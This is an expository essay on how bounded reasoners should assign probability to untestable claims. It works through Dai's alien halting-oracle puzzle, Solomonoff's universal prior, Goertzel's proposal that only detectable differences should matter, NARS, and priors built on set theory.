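# How finite reasoners should assign probability to claims they cannot test

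## The black-box puzzle and the ideas it needs

Inductive reasoning uses what someone has observed to draw conclusions about what they have not, such as predicting tomorrow's sunrise from past ones. The usual formal account is Bayesian. A reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each one a starting probability (its prior), and adjusts those probabilities as evidence comes in. The account doesn't specify where the priors come from. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed giving some probability to every pattern that a computer program could produce, with more probability for shorter programs. This "universal prior" is an idealisation. It draws distinctions that no actual reasoner could check, because actual reasoners are bounded: they have finite memory, time and data. Whether a bounded reasoner should respect those distinctions anyway is a question for both epistemology and the theory of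 computation.

In a July 2005 mailing-list post, *is induction unformalizable?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked readers to imagine that aliens contact Earth. The aliens say that some of the fundamental laws of physics are not computable, meaning that no program could reproduce them. They offer to sell a black box that takes any computer program and correctly answers whether it will ever stop running, at a rate of one question an hour. They provide a free sample on condition that nobody opens it. Earth's scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, and people get ready to spend their savings. But the artificial intelligence that guards Earth against interstellar fraud was programmed with Solomonoff's prior. It assigns zero probability to such a device, concludes that the sample's correct answers were pure luck, and forbids the sale.

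Computer scientists call such a device a halting oracle. Dai argued that some evidence would persuade people the oracle was real, so the universal prior fails to capture what people mean by induction. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, also warned that someone might program an AI with this prior and leave it permanently stuck with the belief that nothing uncomputable exists.

The "UD+ASSA" in that title is the guardian's programming, and the label comes from Hal Finney, another member of the list. Three days before Dai's story, Finney's *UD + ASSA* (2005) set out a theory of everything that exists, in which each pattern of information has a weight equal to the fraction of all programs that produce it. This weighting is the "universal distribution", or UD, which is Solomonoff's prior applied to all of reality. The ASSA, or absolute self-selection assumption, is a rule for reasoning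 about which observer one is likely to be, and the box puzzle does not need it.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

Alan Turing described Turing machines in 1936 as a simple model of following instructions. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For a given state and symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example that uses only two rules when it starts on a blank tape. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1. It therefore writes 010101 and so on for ever.

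Although this looks primitive, most computer scientists accept that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by a fixed procedure (the Church–Turing thesis). Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates it. A laptop is close to being a universal machine, except that its memory is limited. In the mathematical definition, the tape never runs out and a computation can take any amount of time.

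Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. Running a program can show that it stops, but if it is still going after a year, it might stop later or never. A reliable way to tell without waiting would be very valuable. For example, consider a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a single question to the aliens' box would decide the conjecture. Dai suggested using the box in a similar way on the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The box would search exhaustively for a proof either way.

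No program can do the box's job. Christopher Strachey (1965), a British computer scientist, published a proof of this in a letter to a journal, having heard one from Turing in 1953 and forgotten the details. Suppose somebody has written a program T that examines any program and returns "true" if it stops and "false" if it does not. Suppose also that a second program, P, begins by applying T to P itself. If T returns "true", P goes into an endless loop. If T returns "false", P stops at once. Either way, T is wrong about P. The argument does not depend on how T works, so every candidate for T fails on at least one program.

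The argument shows only that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops. It doesn't rule out the box, because the aliens do not say that the box runs a program. Someone could try to make the box fail by building a version of P that consults it, but that would be a program with a box attached, and the aliens promise correct answers only about ordinary programs. Turing studied machines with an oracle attached in 1939, and the mathematics of them contains no contradiction. The argument also doesn't rule out a program that answers correctly for a finite list of programs. Each program either stops or does not, so any finite list has a correct table of answers, and a program can simply contain that table.

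### Updating, and why zero stays at zero

Bayes' rule says how evidence E should change the probability of a hypothesis H:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which the reasoner gets by adding up P(E given H) × P(H) for every hypothesis on the list.

In a simplified version of the alien story, the box either always answers correctly or guesses by tossing a fair coin. The scientists are suspicious and give the first hypothesis a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. They then ask about ten programs whose behaviour they already know, and the box gets all ten right. A perfect box would do this with certainty, and a guessing box would do it with probability 1/1,024. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the box is perfect is now 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999/1,024), or about 0.51. Ten more correct answers would raise it to about 0.999. A reasoner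 who started with a prior of zero would still be at zero after the first ten answers, because 0 / (0 + 1/1,024) = 0.

| Correct answers in a row | Probability that the box is always right, from a prior of 1 in 1,000 | The same, from a prior of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 50.6% | 0 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0 |

The last column shows the guardian's predicament. The rule multiplies by the prior, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The guessing hypothesis therefore keeps a probability of one, even after a run of successes that had a one-in-a-million chance under guessing. If guessing is the only rival, the rule does imply that the successes were luck. But the universal prior includes many other rivals, so we would have to calculate whether the guardian would attribute the successes to chance.

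The same problem arises in simpler settings. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) describe a reasoner estimating the proportion of ravens that are black, who starts by spreading probability evenly over all proportions from 0 to 100 per cent. Because the range is continuous, each exact proportion, including 100 per cent, gets zero probability. The probability that all ravens are black therefore stays at zero even after the reasoner sees a million ravens, all black. If the reasoner had instead put half of the prior on exactly 100 per cent and spread the rest evenly, seeing a hundred black ravens would have raised the probability that all ravens are black to about 99 per cent.

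The first reasoner still makes sensible forecasts. After a thousand black ravens, the even spread gives a probability of about 99 per cent that the next ten will be black too. Only the claim that every raven in an endless series is black stays at zero. So a reasoner can give a hypothesis a prior of zero and still predict well over any finite stretch, which matters a good deal when the hypothesis is about an oracle.

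### The universal prior

Solomonoff took programs as the hypotheses. Write down everything observed so far as a string x of 0s and 1s. Then feed a universal machine with random bits, one coin toss per bit, and ask how likely it is that the output begins with x. That chance is the universal prior of x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal if cutting any bits off its end would stop it from producing x. Counting only minimal programs keeps the sum from including the same program repeatedly with useless bits added to the end. Each program's weight is the chance of generating it by coin tosses, which is 1 in 1,024 for a given 10-bit program and half that for an 11-bit one. Short programs therefore contribute most, and data with a short description gets a high probability, so admirers of the prior see it as an exact form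 of Occam's razor.

To predict, the reasoner divides:

M(next bit is b, given x) = M(x followed by b) / M(x)

In words, this is the share of the weight behind x that also backs b as the next bit. Suppose the data so far is 010101, and pretend that only two programs fit it. A 5-bit program alternates for ever; an 8-bit program alternates for six places and then prints nothing but 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so M(x) is 9/256. The first program goes on with a 0, and its share is 8/256 out of 9/256. The forecast is therefore 8/9 for a 0 and 1/9 for a 1. If a 0 then arrives, the 8-bit program drops out of the sum. This is Bayes' rule again, with programs for hypotheses. (In the real sum some programs print x and then nothing more, so the two forecasts can add up to slightly less than one.)

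Nobody can calculate M exactly. If one runs all programs in parallel and adds the weight of each when its output reaches x, the total rises towards M(x). But a program that has printed nothing so far may still print x later, and there is no general way to tell whether it will, so nobody knows how far the total still has to rise. The forecasts are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such totals. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that a program can only produce estimates that eventually converge, with no guarantee that each is better than the last. A guardian that used the exact prior would therefore be doing something no program can do, even though the guardian itself rules out uncomputable devices. Finney knew that the measure was not computable and thought approximations were good enough.

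The zero comes from the list of hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter give a possible world a prior of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its shortest program. A world whose history depends forever on the answers of a halting oracle has no program, so its prior is zero, and adding it to the list would change no prediction. But any finite string of those answers does have a program, since a program can list them, so M never gives probability zero to anything anyone has seen.

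### Uncomputable, infeasible and unverifiable

The alien story mixes together some properties that need separate names.

Something is *uncomputable* if no program can produce it, however long the program runs. For example, Strachey's argument shows that no program can correctly report, for every piece of code, whether that code will ever get stuck in a loop.

Something is *infeasible* for a reasoner if a program can produce it, but only with more resources than the reasoner has. A few lines of code can recover a lost 128-bit encryption key by trying every possible key, but at a trillion keys a second, trying them all would take about ten billion billion years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions may also need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. Infeasibility depends on the reasoner and can sometimes be overcome with better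 hardware, whereas uncomputability cannot.

A claim is *unverifiable* if no finite set of observations would establish it. The standard example is "All ravens are black." Rathmanner and Hutter quote the sceptic Sextus Empiricus, born around 160 AD, on the point that the cases nobody has examined may always include exceptions. An unverifiable claim can still be refuted, as a single white raven would refute the claim about ravens.

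These properties don't always occur together. A warning light that will blink on and off for ever follows the two-rule program described above, so its behaviour is about as computable as anything can be, but no amount of watching can establish that it will never stop. The lost key is infeasible to find, but anyone who is handed it can verify it in a moment.

The aliens' box is supposed to do something uncomputable, but no one can verify that it does. At one question an hour, a box answers about 877,000 questions in a century, and the correct answers, at one bit each, take up roughly 110 kilobytes. A second box could have no oracle and instead run an ordinary computation, though one far larger than anything on Earth, that gives the right answer for every program up to a length nobody will ever exceed. Buyers could not tell the two boxes apart, because they differ only on questions that no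 one will ever ask. Yet the universal prior gives the second box some positive probability and the true oracle none.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who replied to Dai, thought a reasoner's probabilities should not reflect a difference it could never detect. He held that a finite mind should give "uncomputable" and "uncomputable with the resources I have" the same probability. Dai wanted a prior that gives uncomputable things some probability. Finney at first defended giving them zero probability and concluded that the aliens were cheating. A day later, in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) granted that only someone absolutely certain that halting oracles cannot exist should build a theory of reality on a prior that gives them zero probability. Sterkenburg examines a reading on which the prior serves as a benchmark for computable methods of prediction and makes no claim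 about what the world contains.

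## The view that only detectable differences should affect probability

Goertzel answered Dai the same evening. Goertzel (2005), in *RE: is induction unformalizable?*, proposed that to a finite mind the word "uncomputable" means, in effect, "uncomputable with the resources I have". Let X be anything the mind is wondering about, such as the rule behind the box's answers, and let I be the mind's resources. The two probabilities should then match:

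P(X is uncomputable) = P(X is uncomputable within resources I)

His reason was that no evidence the mind could comprehend would distinguish the two sides. He concluded that any formal theory of induction that gives them different values wrongly models induction as a finite mind experiences it. He thought people could still formalise induction, as long as the probability of a claim comes from evidence the reasoner has encountered. On his account, paradoxes like the alien box arise only when somebody discusses induction from outside any particular reasoner's experience.

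The view that only detectable differences should affect probability fits a wider outlook, in which the mind constructs physical reality out of patterns in its perceptions. Goertzel (2006) wrote in *The Hidden Pattern* that he was drawn to this outlook, although he also saw value in the opposite one.

### The case for the premise

Everything a bounded reasoner ever observes fits into a finite string of bits, and the reasoner can infer very little about the string's source. A program could list the string, as with the box's answers. Other programs print the same string and then continue forever, and some of these are far too long or slow for the reasoner to run. An uncomputable process could also begin with the same string. The logician Martin Davis, who wrote *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, has argued, against people who hope to build machines more powerful than Turing's,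 that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one.

Perhaps the buyers could do better by learning how the box works. *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, a thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, discusses this possibility. Suppose a physical theory predicts that a certain device solves the halting problem. Someone asks the device whether a search for contradictions in the standard axioms of set theory would ever stop, and it answers no. If the device works, the axioms are consistent. But a sceptic who thinks they are inconsistent can reply that the experiment has refuted the physical theory. *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, which describes this case, holds that no experiment could decide between these two conclusions.

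One person on the list disagreed that a computation has to be finitely checkable before anyone can be certain of it. In another message under the same title, someone replied by asking how anyone could be more confident in the machine than in the theory behind it. If the theory predicts a constant of nature whose digits encode the halting problem, someone has to check that constant.

All this makes certainty about an oracle look unattainable, but Goertzel needs the stronger premise that no evidence could favour one side even slightly. If a theory had passed thousands of other experiments and also predicted that halting oracles exist, most scientists would think an oracle more likely than before. So the premise is secure when the only evidence is the box's answers, but less secure for evidence in general. The buyers in Dai's story have only the answers and the aliens' word.

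### What Goertzel conceded

Goertzel also forwarded the story to some colleagues and passed on a reply from one of them, Moshe Looks, which he described as basically the same solution in different words. Looks's best guess was a box like the second one described earlier, which is right only about programs up to some size S, with S being something like the number of atoms in the universe. Dai answered that the guardian's probability for such a box falls towards zero as S grows, whereas a person's would level off at some positive number. Goertzel agreed, but denied that this made induction impossible to formalise. He blamed algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest programs that underlies the universal prior, which he thought was the wrong tool for describing how people learn.

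A box that is right about all programs up to 1,001 bits is also right about all programs up to 1,000 bits, so a reasoner's probability that the box is right up to S bits can only fall or stay level as S rises. In standard probability theory, it approaches the probability that the box is right for every S, which would make it a true oracle. Suppose someone gives 3 per cent to the box being right up to 100 bits and 2.1 per cent to its being right up to 1,000 bits, and the figures level off at 2 per cent. This person gives the box a 2 per cent chance of being a true oracle. If they learned that it was right up to 1,000 bits, they would raise that chance to 2/2.1, or about 95 per cent.

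For such a person, "right about everything" and "right about everything up to a vast size" have nearly the same probability, which is close to what Goertzel wanted. But the two probabilities converge only because the person assigned some probability to a true oracle at the start, which the guardian did not do.

(The step from the levelling-off to the oracle depends on an axiom called countable additivity. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected that axiom, and a follower of his could keep the 2 per cent limit and still give the oracle zero.)

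Goertzel was later less critical of idealised theories. *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?* (Goertzel, 2010) discusses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which pursues goals with unlimited computing power. Goertzel granted that no real mind works like that, but suggested that real minds might come closer to it as they gained resources, though he wasn't sure this was the best way to think about AIXI.

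### Counting evidence in NARS

Goertzel's example of a theory built on experience was NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System designed by the AI researcher Pei Wang. NARS has a fixed amount of processing power, its questions come with deadlines, and new information may contradict what it already holds. Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, argues that the usual logical definition of truth is no help to a system in this position. On that definition, a statement is true if it matches the facts in a model of the world, and NARS has no access to such a model. Wang therefore defines the truth value of a statement by the evidence for it in the system's experience, using two numbers:

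frequency = positive evidence / all evidence

confidence = all evidence / (all evidence + k)

The constant k stands for a fixed amount of future evidence, which Wang sets to 1 by default. If nine of ten observed ravens are black, "ravens are black" has a frequency of 9/10 and a confidence of 10/11.

Suppose the scientists ask the box about 99 programs whose behaviour they already know, and it gets all 99 right. With k = 1, the statement "the box's answers are correct" has a frequency of 99/99 = 1 and a confidence of 99/100 = 0.99. After a single correct answer the confidence would have been only 0.5, and before any tests it would have been 0 and the frequency would have been undefined. A confidence of 0.99 here means that one more test can move the frequency by at most 0.01, since the frequency will either stay at 1 or fall to 0.99. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang warns that high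 confidence means new evidence will change the frequency less, not that the frequency is closer to the true probability.

Wang (2011) argues in *Formalization of Evidence* that a single number lacks the information needed to revise it, and therefore uses a pair of numbers. A box with one correct answer out of two and a box with 50 out of 100 both have a frequency of 0.5, but one more success raises the first to 0.67 and the second only to 0.505. A Bayesian would reply that a Bayesian's belief isn't just a single number either. If someone spreads probability over every possible success rate, as in the earlier raven example, their beliefs also become harder to change as evidence accumulates.

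A confidence of exactly 1 would require infinite evidence, so NARS can approach full truth but never reach it. The pair (1, 0.99) summarizes the box's record. NARS defines truth values by evidence, so any device with the same record would get the same pair, whether it was a true oracle, a huge ordinary computation or a lucky guesser. This causes no contradiction, because the pairs are not probabilities and don't have to add up like them.

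Goertzel's equation, however, equates probabilities, and NARS has none, so the example he offered Dai can't support it. Goertzel told Dai that he didn't fully accept NARS and had his own related theory, grounded in probability. That theory became Probabilistic Logic Networks, or PLN, which he and his colleagues designed to behave roughly like NARS when evidence is scarce and more like Bayesian statistics when it is plentiful (Goertzel 2024, *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*). Unlike NARS, which avoids prior probabilities, PLN gives each concept a background probability that depends on the context, so that "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life and less probable in cosmic physics. When those background probabilities are well known, PLN's inductive conclusions become strongly Bayesian and diverge from those of NARS.

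### Distinction graphs and bets that someone can settle

Much later, Goertzel (2019), in *Distinction Graphs and Graphtropy*, formalized what an observer can tell apart. He represents each thing the observer might meet as a dot and joins two dots if the observer cannot distinguish them. He defines a body of information as the set of distinctions that a particular observer draws. He also gives a counting argument that an observer with K bits of algorithmic information (the length of its shortest description) can distinguish at most 2^K things. A 10-bit observer could therefore sort the million or so possible 20-bit strings into at most 1,024 groups, with about a thousand strings in each on average.

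That picture of separate groups assumes that if A looks the same as B, and B the same as C, then A looks the same as C. Goertzel points out that this generally fails for real observers, because a series of changes too small to notice can turn one thing into a quite different one. A chain of links in a graph can therefore connect two things that the observer easily tells apart.

De Finetti arrived at a similar concern with evidence by thinking about bets. He defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Somebody has to be able to settle such a bet. They could settle a bet that the box will get the next hundred checkable questions right, but not a bet that it is a true oracle, because one wrong answer could lose that bet but no finite run of right answers could win it. A ticket that pays only when someone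 has established that the box is an oracle never pays, so it is worth nothing. A ticket against the oracle pays only if someone catches a mistake, so its fair price is the probability of catching one. Those two prices need not add up to £1, and we cannot learn from either how likely the box is to be an oracle. If de Finetti was right, the left-hand side of Goertzel's equation has no probability in the betting sense.

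### Testing the equation

Goertzel wrote that if nothing in a reasoner's evidence could separate two claims, they must have equal probability. This is the strongest of several conclusions one might draw. A weaker one is that evidence leaves the odds between the claims where the prior put them. One could also conclude only that moving probability from one claim to the other cannot affect any bet on what the reasoner will observe.

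Equal probability runs into trouble with logic. If no program at all can produce X, then no program within the reasoner's resources can produce it. The reverse does not hold, because X might be computable but infeasible. So

P(uncomputable within I) = P(uncomputable) + P(computable but infeasible)

and Goertzel's equation holds only if the last term is zero. A reasoner who accepted it would have to be certain that whatever it lacks the resources to compute, nobody could ever compute. Looks's best guess about the box was an ordinary device with resources far beyond ours, which is exactly the kind of possibility that would get zero and stay there.

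There are serious reasons to keep that possibility open. The computer scientist John Case argues that the world's expected behaviour is algorithmic, and discusses the possibility that computing it is infeasible. It's also easy to satisfy the equation in an unhelpful way. If we remove every program that is too long or too slow for the reasoner from the universal prior, the resulting prior assigns zero to both uncomputable and infeasible sources. The two sides of the equation then match, but a guardian using this prior would be even harder to persuade than Dai's.

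Mathematics also has cases where the two sides are as far apart as possible. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem. Roughly, for any reasonable limit on running time, there are yes-or-no problems that no program can solve within the limit but some program can solve with somewhat more time. The proof resembles Strachey's but adds a clock, and the idea also applies to a reasoner with a fixed budget.

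Suppose a reasoner with resources I can run only programs of up to n bits, for up to T steps each. Let D be the task of taking any program of up to n bits and answering "no" if that program outputs "yes" within T steps when run on its own text, and "yes" otherwise. D is computable, since each run ends after T steps. But no program q that the reasoner can run performs D. When q is run on its own text, any answer it outputs within T steps is wrong by the definition of D, and if it outputs none in that time, it has failed. So the probability that D is uncomputable is 0, and the probability that D is uncomputable within resources I is 1.

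Chess, generalised to boards of any size, is a less artificial example. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that the time needed to find the winner from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board. The problem is still computable, because a simple program can solve it by working through all the positions.

The same problem arises outside computation. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins in a sealed room and melts them down before anyone looks. The claim "the first coin landed heads" has a probability of 1/2 and "both coins landed heads" has a probability of 1/4, although no evidence will ever distinguish them. If only detectable differences affected probability, the two claims would be equally probable, so the chance of heads followed by tails would be zero. The same argument about tails would make the chance of tails followed by heads zero as well,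 and a reasoner who had seen neither coin would be certain that they matched.

Goertzel's own observation about chains of indistinguishable things raises a further problem. Imagine a series of boxes that are right 100 per cent of the time, 99.9 per cent, 99.8 per cent, and so on down to 50 per cent. Ninety-nine tests can hardly separate neighbours in this series, because a perfect box passes them all and a 99.9 per cent box does so about 91 per cent of the time. If things that are hard to tell apart had to be equally probable, each box would be as probable as the next, so the perfect box would be as probable as the 50 per cent box. Yet the tests easily separate those two, since the 50 per cent box has less than one chance in 10^29 of passing all 99. Goertzel's 2019 paper also has a version of the graph with weighted links, for observers who can tell two things apart only some of the time,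 which suits this case much better than a rule with a sharp cut-off.

### Whether proofs count as evidence

A defender of Goertzel could say that a proof is evidence. Someone who has followed the argument about D has excellent evidence that D is computable and that no program within the available resource limits performs it. For that person, the premise that nothing separates the two sides is false, so the equation doesn't apply. The principle would then apply only to what remains after the reasoner has used all the proofs and observations it can understand. Wang's account of NARS is compatible with this, because he thinks a system with insufficient knowledge can still treat mature subjects such as mathematics as self-contained areas where it reasons from fixed axioms.

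This is a good reply, but accepting it means abandoning the equation. If proofs count as evidence, so does the one-line proof that everything uncomputable is also uncomputable within I. Any reasoner able to understand the equation can follow that proof, and can also see that something uncomputable within I may still be computable. So the reasoner always has evidence that distinguishes the two sides of the equation, even when X is the sealed box.

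Wang's theory conflicts with Goertzel's remark that the two phrases are "effectively synonymous" to a finite mind, which he might offer as a defense. On that theory, the meaning of a term consists of its experienced relations with other terms. For anyone who knows about D, "uncomputable" and "uncomputable within I" have different relations to other terms, so the theory gives them different meanings. They might be synonyms for a much simpler mind that had never encountered a proof about computation.

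The principle does better with claims that exclude each other. Suppose the reasoner gives equal probability to "the rule behind the box is uncomputable" and "the rule is computable but infeasible". These can't both be true, so neither needs to have probability zero, and the right-hand side of Goertzel's equation becomes twice the left. But the result depends on how the reasoner divides up the possibilities. It could split the infeasible rules into those that need up to a thousand times its resources and those that need more. If the box's answers couldn't distinguish these either, the reasoner would have to treat three claims equally, and the share of "uncomputable" would fall from a half to a third without any new evidence. To avoid this, the reasoner has to decide which list of claims to treat equally, which amounts to choosing a prior.

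### What evidence does to the odds

The weaker conclusion about odds follows directly from Bayes' rule. Dividing the rule for one hypothesis by the rule for another gives

P(H₁ given E) / P(H₂ given E) = [P(E given H₁) / P(E given H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

If both hypotheses make the evidence equally likely, the ratio in the first bracket is 1, and the evidence leaves their odds unchanged. Suppose the scientists start with one chance in a million that the box is a true oracle and one in a thousand that it is a huge ordinary computation that correctly answers every question they will ever ask. They give the rest of the probability to guessing by coin toss.

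| Correct answers in a row | Guessing | Huge ordinary computation | True oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 50.6% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| 99 | almost 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The evidence rules out guessing, which makes a true oracle about a thousand times more probable than before. But the ordinary computation remains a thousand times more probable than the oracle, so the oracle's probability can never exceed 1 in 1,001. A scientist who started with the opposite odds would keep those too. Bayes' rule provides no reason for either scientist to move towards equal odds.

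People already use something other than evidence to set the odds between theories that fit the evidence equally well. The essay *a priori* gives the example of a theory that Occam's razor works until 8 October 2007 and then stops. On the day before, that theory fits all past observations as well as the theory that the razor simply works, yet people prefer the simpler theory. The example doesn't refute Goertzel, because his principle concerns differences that no evidence could ever reveal, and observations after 8 October could distinguish these two theories.

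### What matters to a bet

The conclusion about bets also holds. If two hypotheses both give probability L to some observation, together they contribute

L × P(H₁) + L × P(H₂) = L × [P(H₁) + P(H₂)]

to its overall probability. Only the sum of the priors matters. In the example above, the scientists could move the entire one in a thousand from the ordinary computation to the oracle, and every forecast of the box's answers to questions they will actually ask would stay the same. So would the price they should pay for it. Finney made a similar point in his reply to Dai: a box that solved every problem people gave it would probably be worth the money even if it wasn't a true oracle.

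This conclusion is weaker than Goertzel's equation, and it applies only to hypotheses that make the same predictions about everything the reasoner might observe. "Uncomputable" and "infeasible" are broad categories, and an infeasible rule's predictions could easily differ from an oracle's within the first hour. Applying the conclusion also requires specifying which observations the reasoner can make, which later work in computer science does by specifying which tests are feasible. Without such a limit, the predictions may match only temporarily. If an ordinary box is right about every program up to 1,000 bits and then starts guessing, it will look like an oracle only until the buyers can check its answer about a program of 1,001 bits.

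## The view that uncomputable possibilities deserve some probability

Dai objected to assigning a halting oracle zero probability. People find one very unlikely but not impossible, and he wanted a prior that could express the difference. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, later took the same position. Demski argued that nobody can say whether the universe is computable, but an uncomputable one is at least conceivable, so a truly universal prior should include it. Dai quoted this argument and agreed with it in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009).

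A possibility can't deserve positive probability just because it is conceivable, though. At most ten mutually exclusive possibilities can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so all those with positive probability fit in a single numbered list. Infinite sequences of coin tosses are all conceivable, but Georg Cantor proved that there are too many of them for any such list, so every prior gives zero probability to nearly all of them. Dai and Demski therefore need another reason to give the halting oracle positive probability, and theirs is that it has a short description.

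Suppose physicists measured a constant of nature and noticed that its nth binary digit was 1 whenever the nth program stopped and 0 whenever it ran forever. That law can be stated in one line, but no program can produce the digits. If the law held for thousands of digits, many people would take it seriously. Demski argues in the blog post *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model* (2007) that an AI should be able to form definable but uncomputable models like this one, because physicists and mathematicians do so all the time.

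A program could also use such a model. In *The Importance of Uncomputable Models* (2009), Demski describes models with "holes", which are meaningful questions that no computation can definitively answer. A program that believed the law about the constant could predict the digit for any piece of code it had seen stop or could prove would never stop, but it would have to leave the other digits open.

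### Stronger machines and richer languages

The obvious repair is to build the prior on a stronger machine, a universal machine with a halting oracle attached. This machine reads random bits, and the prior weights each output by the chance that the machine produces it. A short program can then print all the correct answers by querying the oracle about one piece of code after another. If that program takes 200 bits, the true oracle gets a prior of at least 2^(−200), which is tiny, but evidence can raise it.

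Dai rejected this repair in the same post as the alien story, because the problem recurs with a stronger oracle. Strachey's argument still works for programs that can use the box. If one of them could determine which box-using programs stop, another could use it to predict its own behavior and then do the opposite. Only a stronger oracle could determine which of these programs stop, and the repaired prior gives that oracle zero probability. A prior built on the stronger oracle would exclude the next one up, and so on without end.

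Dai had earlier proposed skipping the ladder by measuring simplicity in the language of set theory, in which mathematicians can define almost everything they study. If the language has n symbols, each description of length l adds n^(−l) to the weight of the object it describes. With 20 symbols, a ten-symbol description adds about one ten-trillionth. No description can be the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the total weight finite. Each oracle on the ladder has a definition in set theory, so each gets some probability.

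Finney asked whether this prior was well defined. One can find out what a program contributes to Solomonoff's prior by running it and looking at the output, but nothing similar works for descriptions in set theory. Someone later raised a hard case with Dai, the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms neither prove nor refute it. Dai replied that the description should count towards whichever number is correct, even though nobody knows how to find out. He compared this with the difficulty of using Solomonoff's prior, which nobody can calculate either. But estimates of Solomonoff's prior eventually converge, whereas no known procedure converges on the truth about the continuum hypothesis.

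Even the set-theoretic prior assigns zero probability to some possibilities, such as Dai's example of a device that correctly decides every statement of set theory. The prior gives probability only to what can be described in the language of set theory, and a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski shows that this device's answers cannot be. Suppose some phrase D in that language described the device's complete list of answers. Someone could then construct a sentence that amounts to "the list described by D marks this sentence false". If the list marks the sentence true, the sentence is false, and if the list marks it false, the sentence is true. Either way the list contains a mistake, so no phrase D describes the answers of a device that is always right.

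Dai's 2012 post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* makes the same argument about a device that judges sentences of second-order logic, which can refer to all collections of things as well as to the things themselves. A commenter objected that such a device was inconceivable, because people could ask it whether it was about to answer "no". Dai replied that the device would judge only sentences of the logic, not every claim about the universe that contained it. The same restriction keeps the halting oracle free of contradiction.

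### The first number that a prior neglects

In 2009 Dai gave a shorter argument that does not start from any particular device. He based it on Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in under twenty words". That phrase seems to define the number, yet it has only twelve words.

Under any prior P over the whole numbers, the probabilities add up to at most 1, so only finitely many numbers can have a probability above a given threshold. Dai set the threshold at 1/(3↑↑↑3). In Donald Knuth's notation for huge numbers, 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3^3^3 and so on, with that many 3s. Let x be the smallest number whose probability under P is below the threshold.

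That sentence is a short description of x. Even if defining P takes another 5,000 characters, at eight bits each, a prior that favors short descriptions would give x a probability of roughly 2^(−40,000), or one in 10^12,000. This is vastly more than 1/3↑↑↑3. So P gives x far less probability than its simplicity seems to warrant, and the same is true of any other prior that someone could write down.

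A commenter on the 2012 post replied that this is not a description under Solomonoff's prior, because no program can use it to compute x. Dai asked how anyone could be so sure that no uncomputable physics would let someone find x and present it to us. The aliens' box could in principle find x for Solomonoff's prior. For each number in turn, the buyers would write a program that adds up the weight of every program that prints the number and stops if the total reaches the threshold, then ask the box whether it stops. The first "no" would identify x, barring an exact tie. The Berry argument therefore relies on the same intuition as the alien story, and someone who already gives oracles zero probability can dismiss x for the same reason.

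Demski asked whether the paradox depended on tying probability to description length. Dai answered with a version based on dominance. One prior dominates another if some constant c above zero makes its probability for every object at least c times the other's. If c is 1/1,000, for instance, the first prior never gives anything less than a thousandth of what the second gives it. A universal prior is supposed to dominate all its rivals. Given any P, Dai constructed a rival P' that P doesn't dominate:

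1. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, find x_n, the smallest number to which P gives less than 1/3↑↑↑n.
2. Let P' give x_n a probability of 1/3^n. If the x_n are all different, this uses up half of the total.
3. For all other numbers, multiply P's probabilities by whatever constant makes the total 1.

Suppose P gives each whole number k from 1 upwards a probability of 1/2^k. The constant in the third step is then about 2/3, and the rival looks like this:

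| n | x_n | Probability under P | Probability under P' | P' divided by P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 43 | 1 in 8.8 trillion | 1/9 | about 977 billion |
| 3 | too large to write out | below 1/3↑↑↑3 | 1/27 | more than 3↑↑↑3 / 27 |

The ratio grows without limit, so no constant c works. Dai added that defining P' requires a language at most one level richer than the one that defines P.

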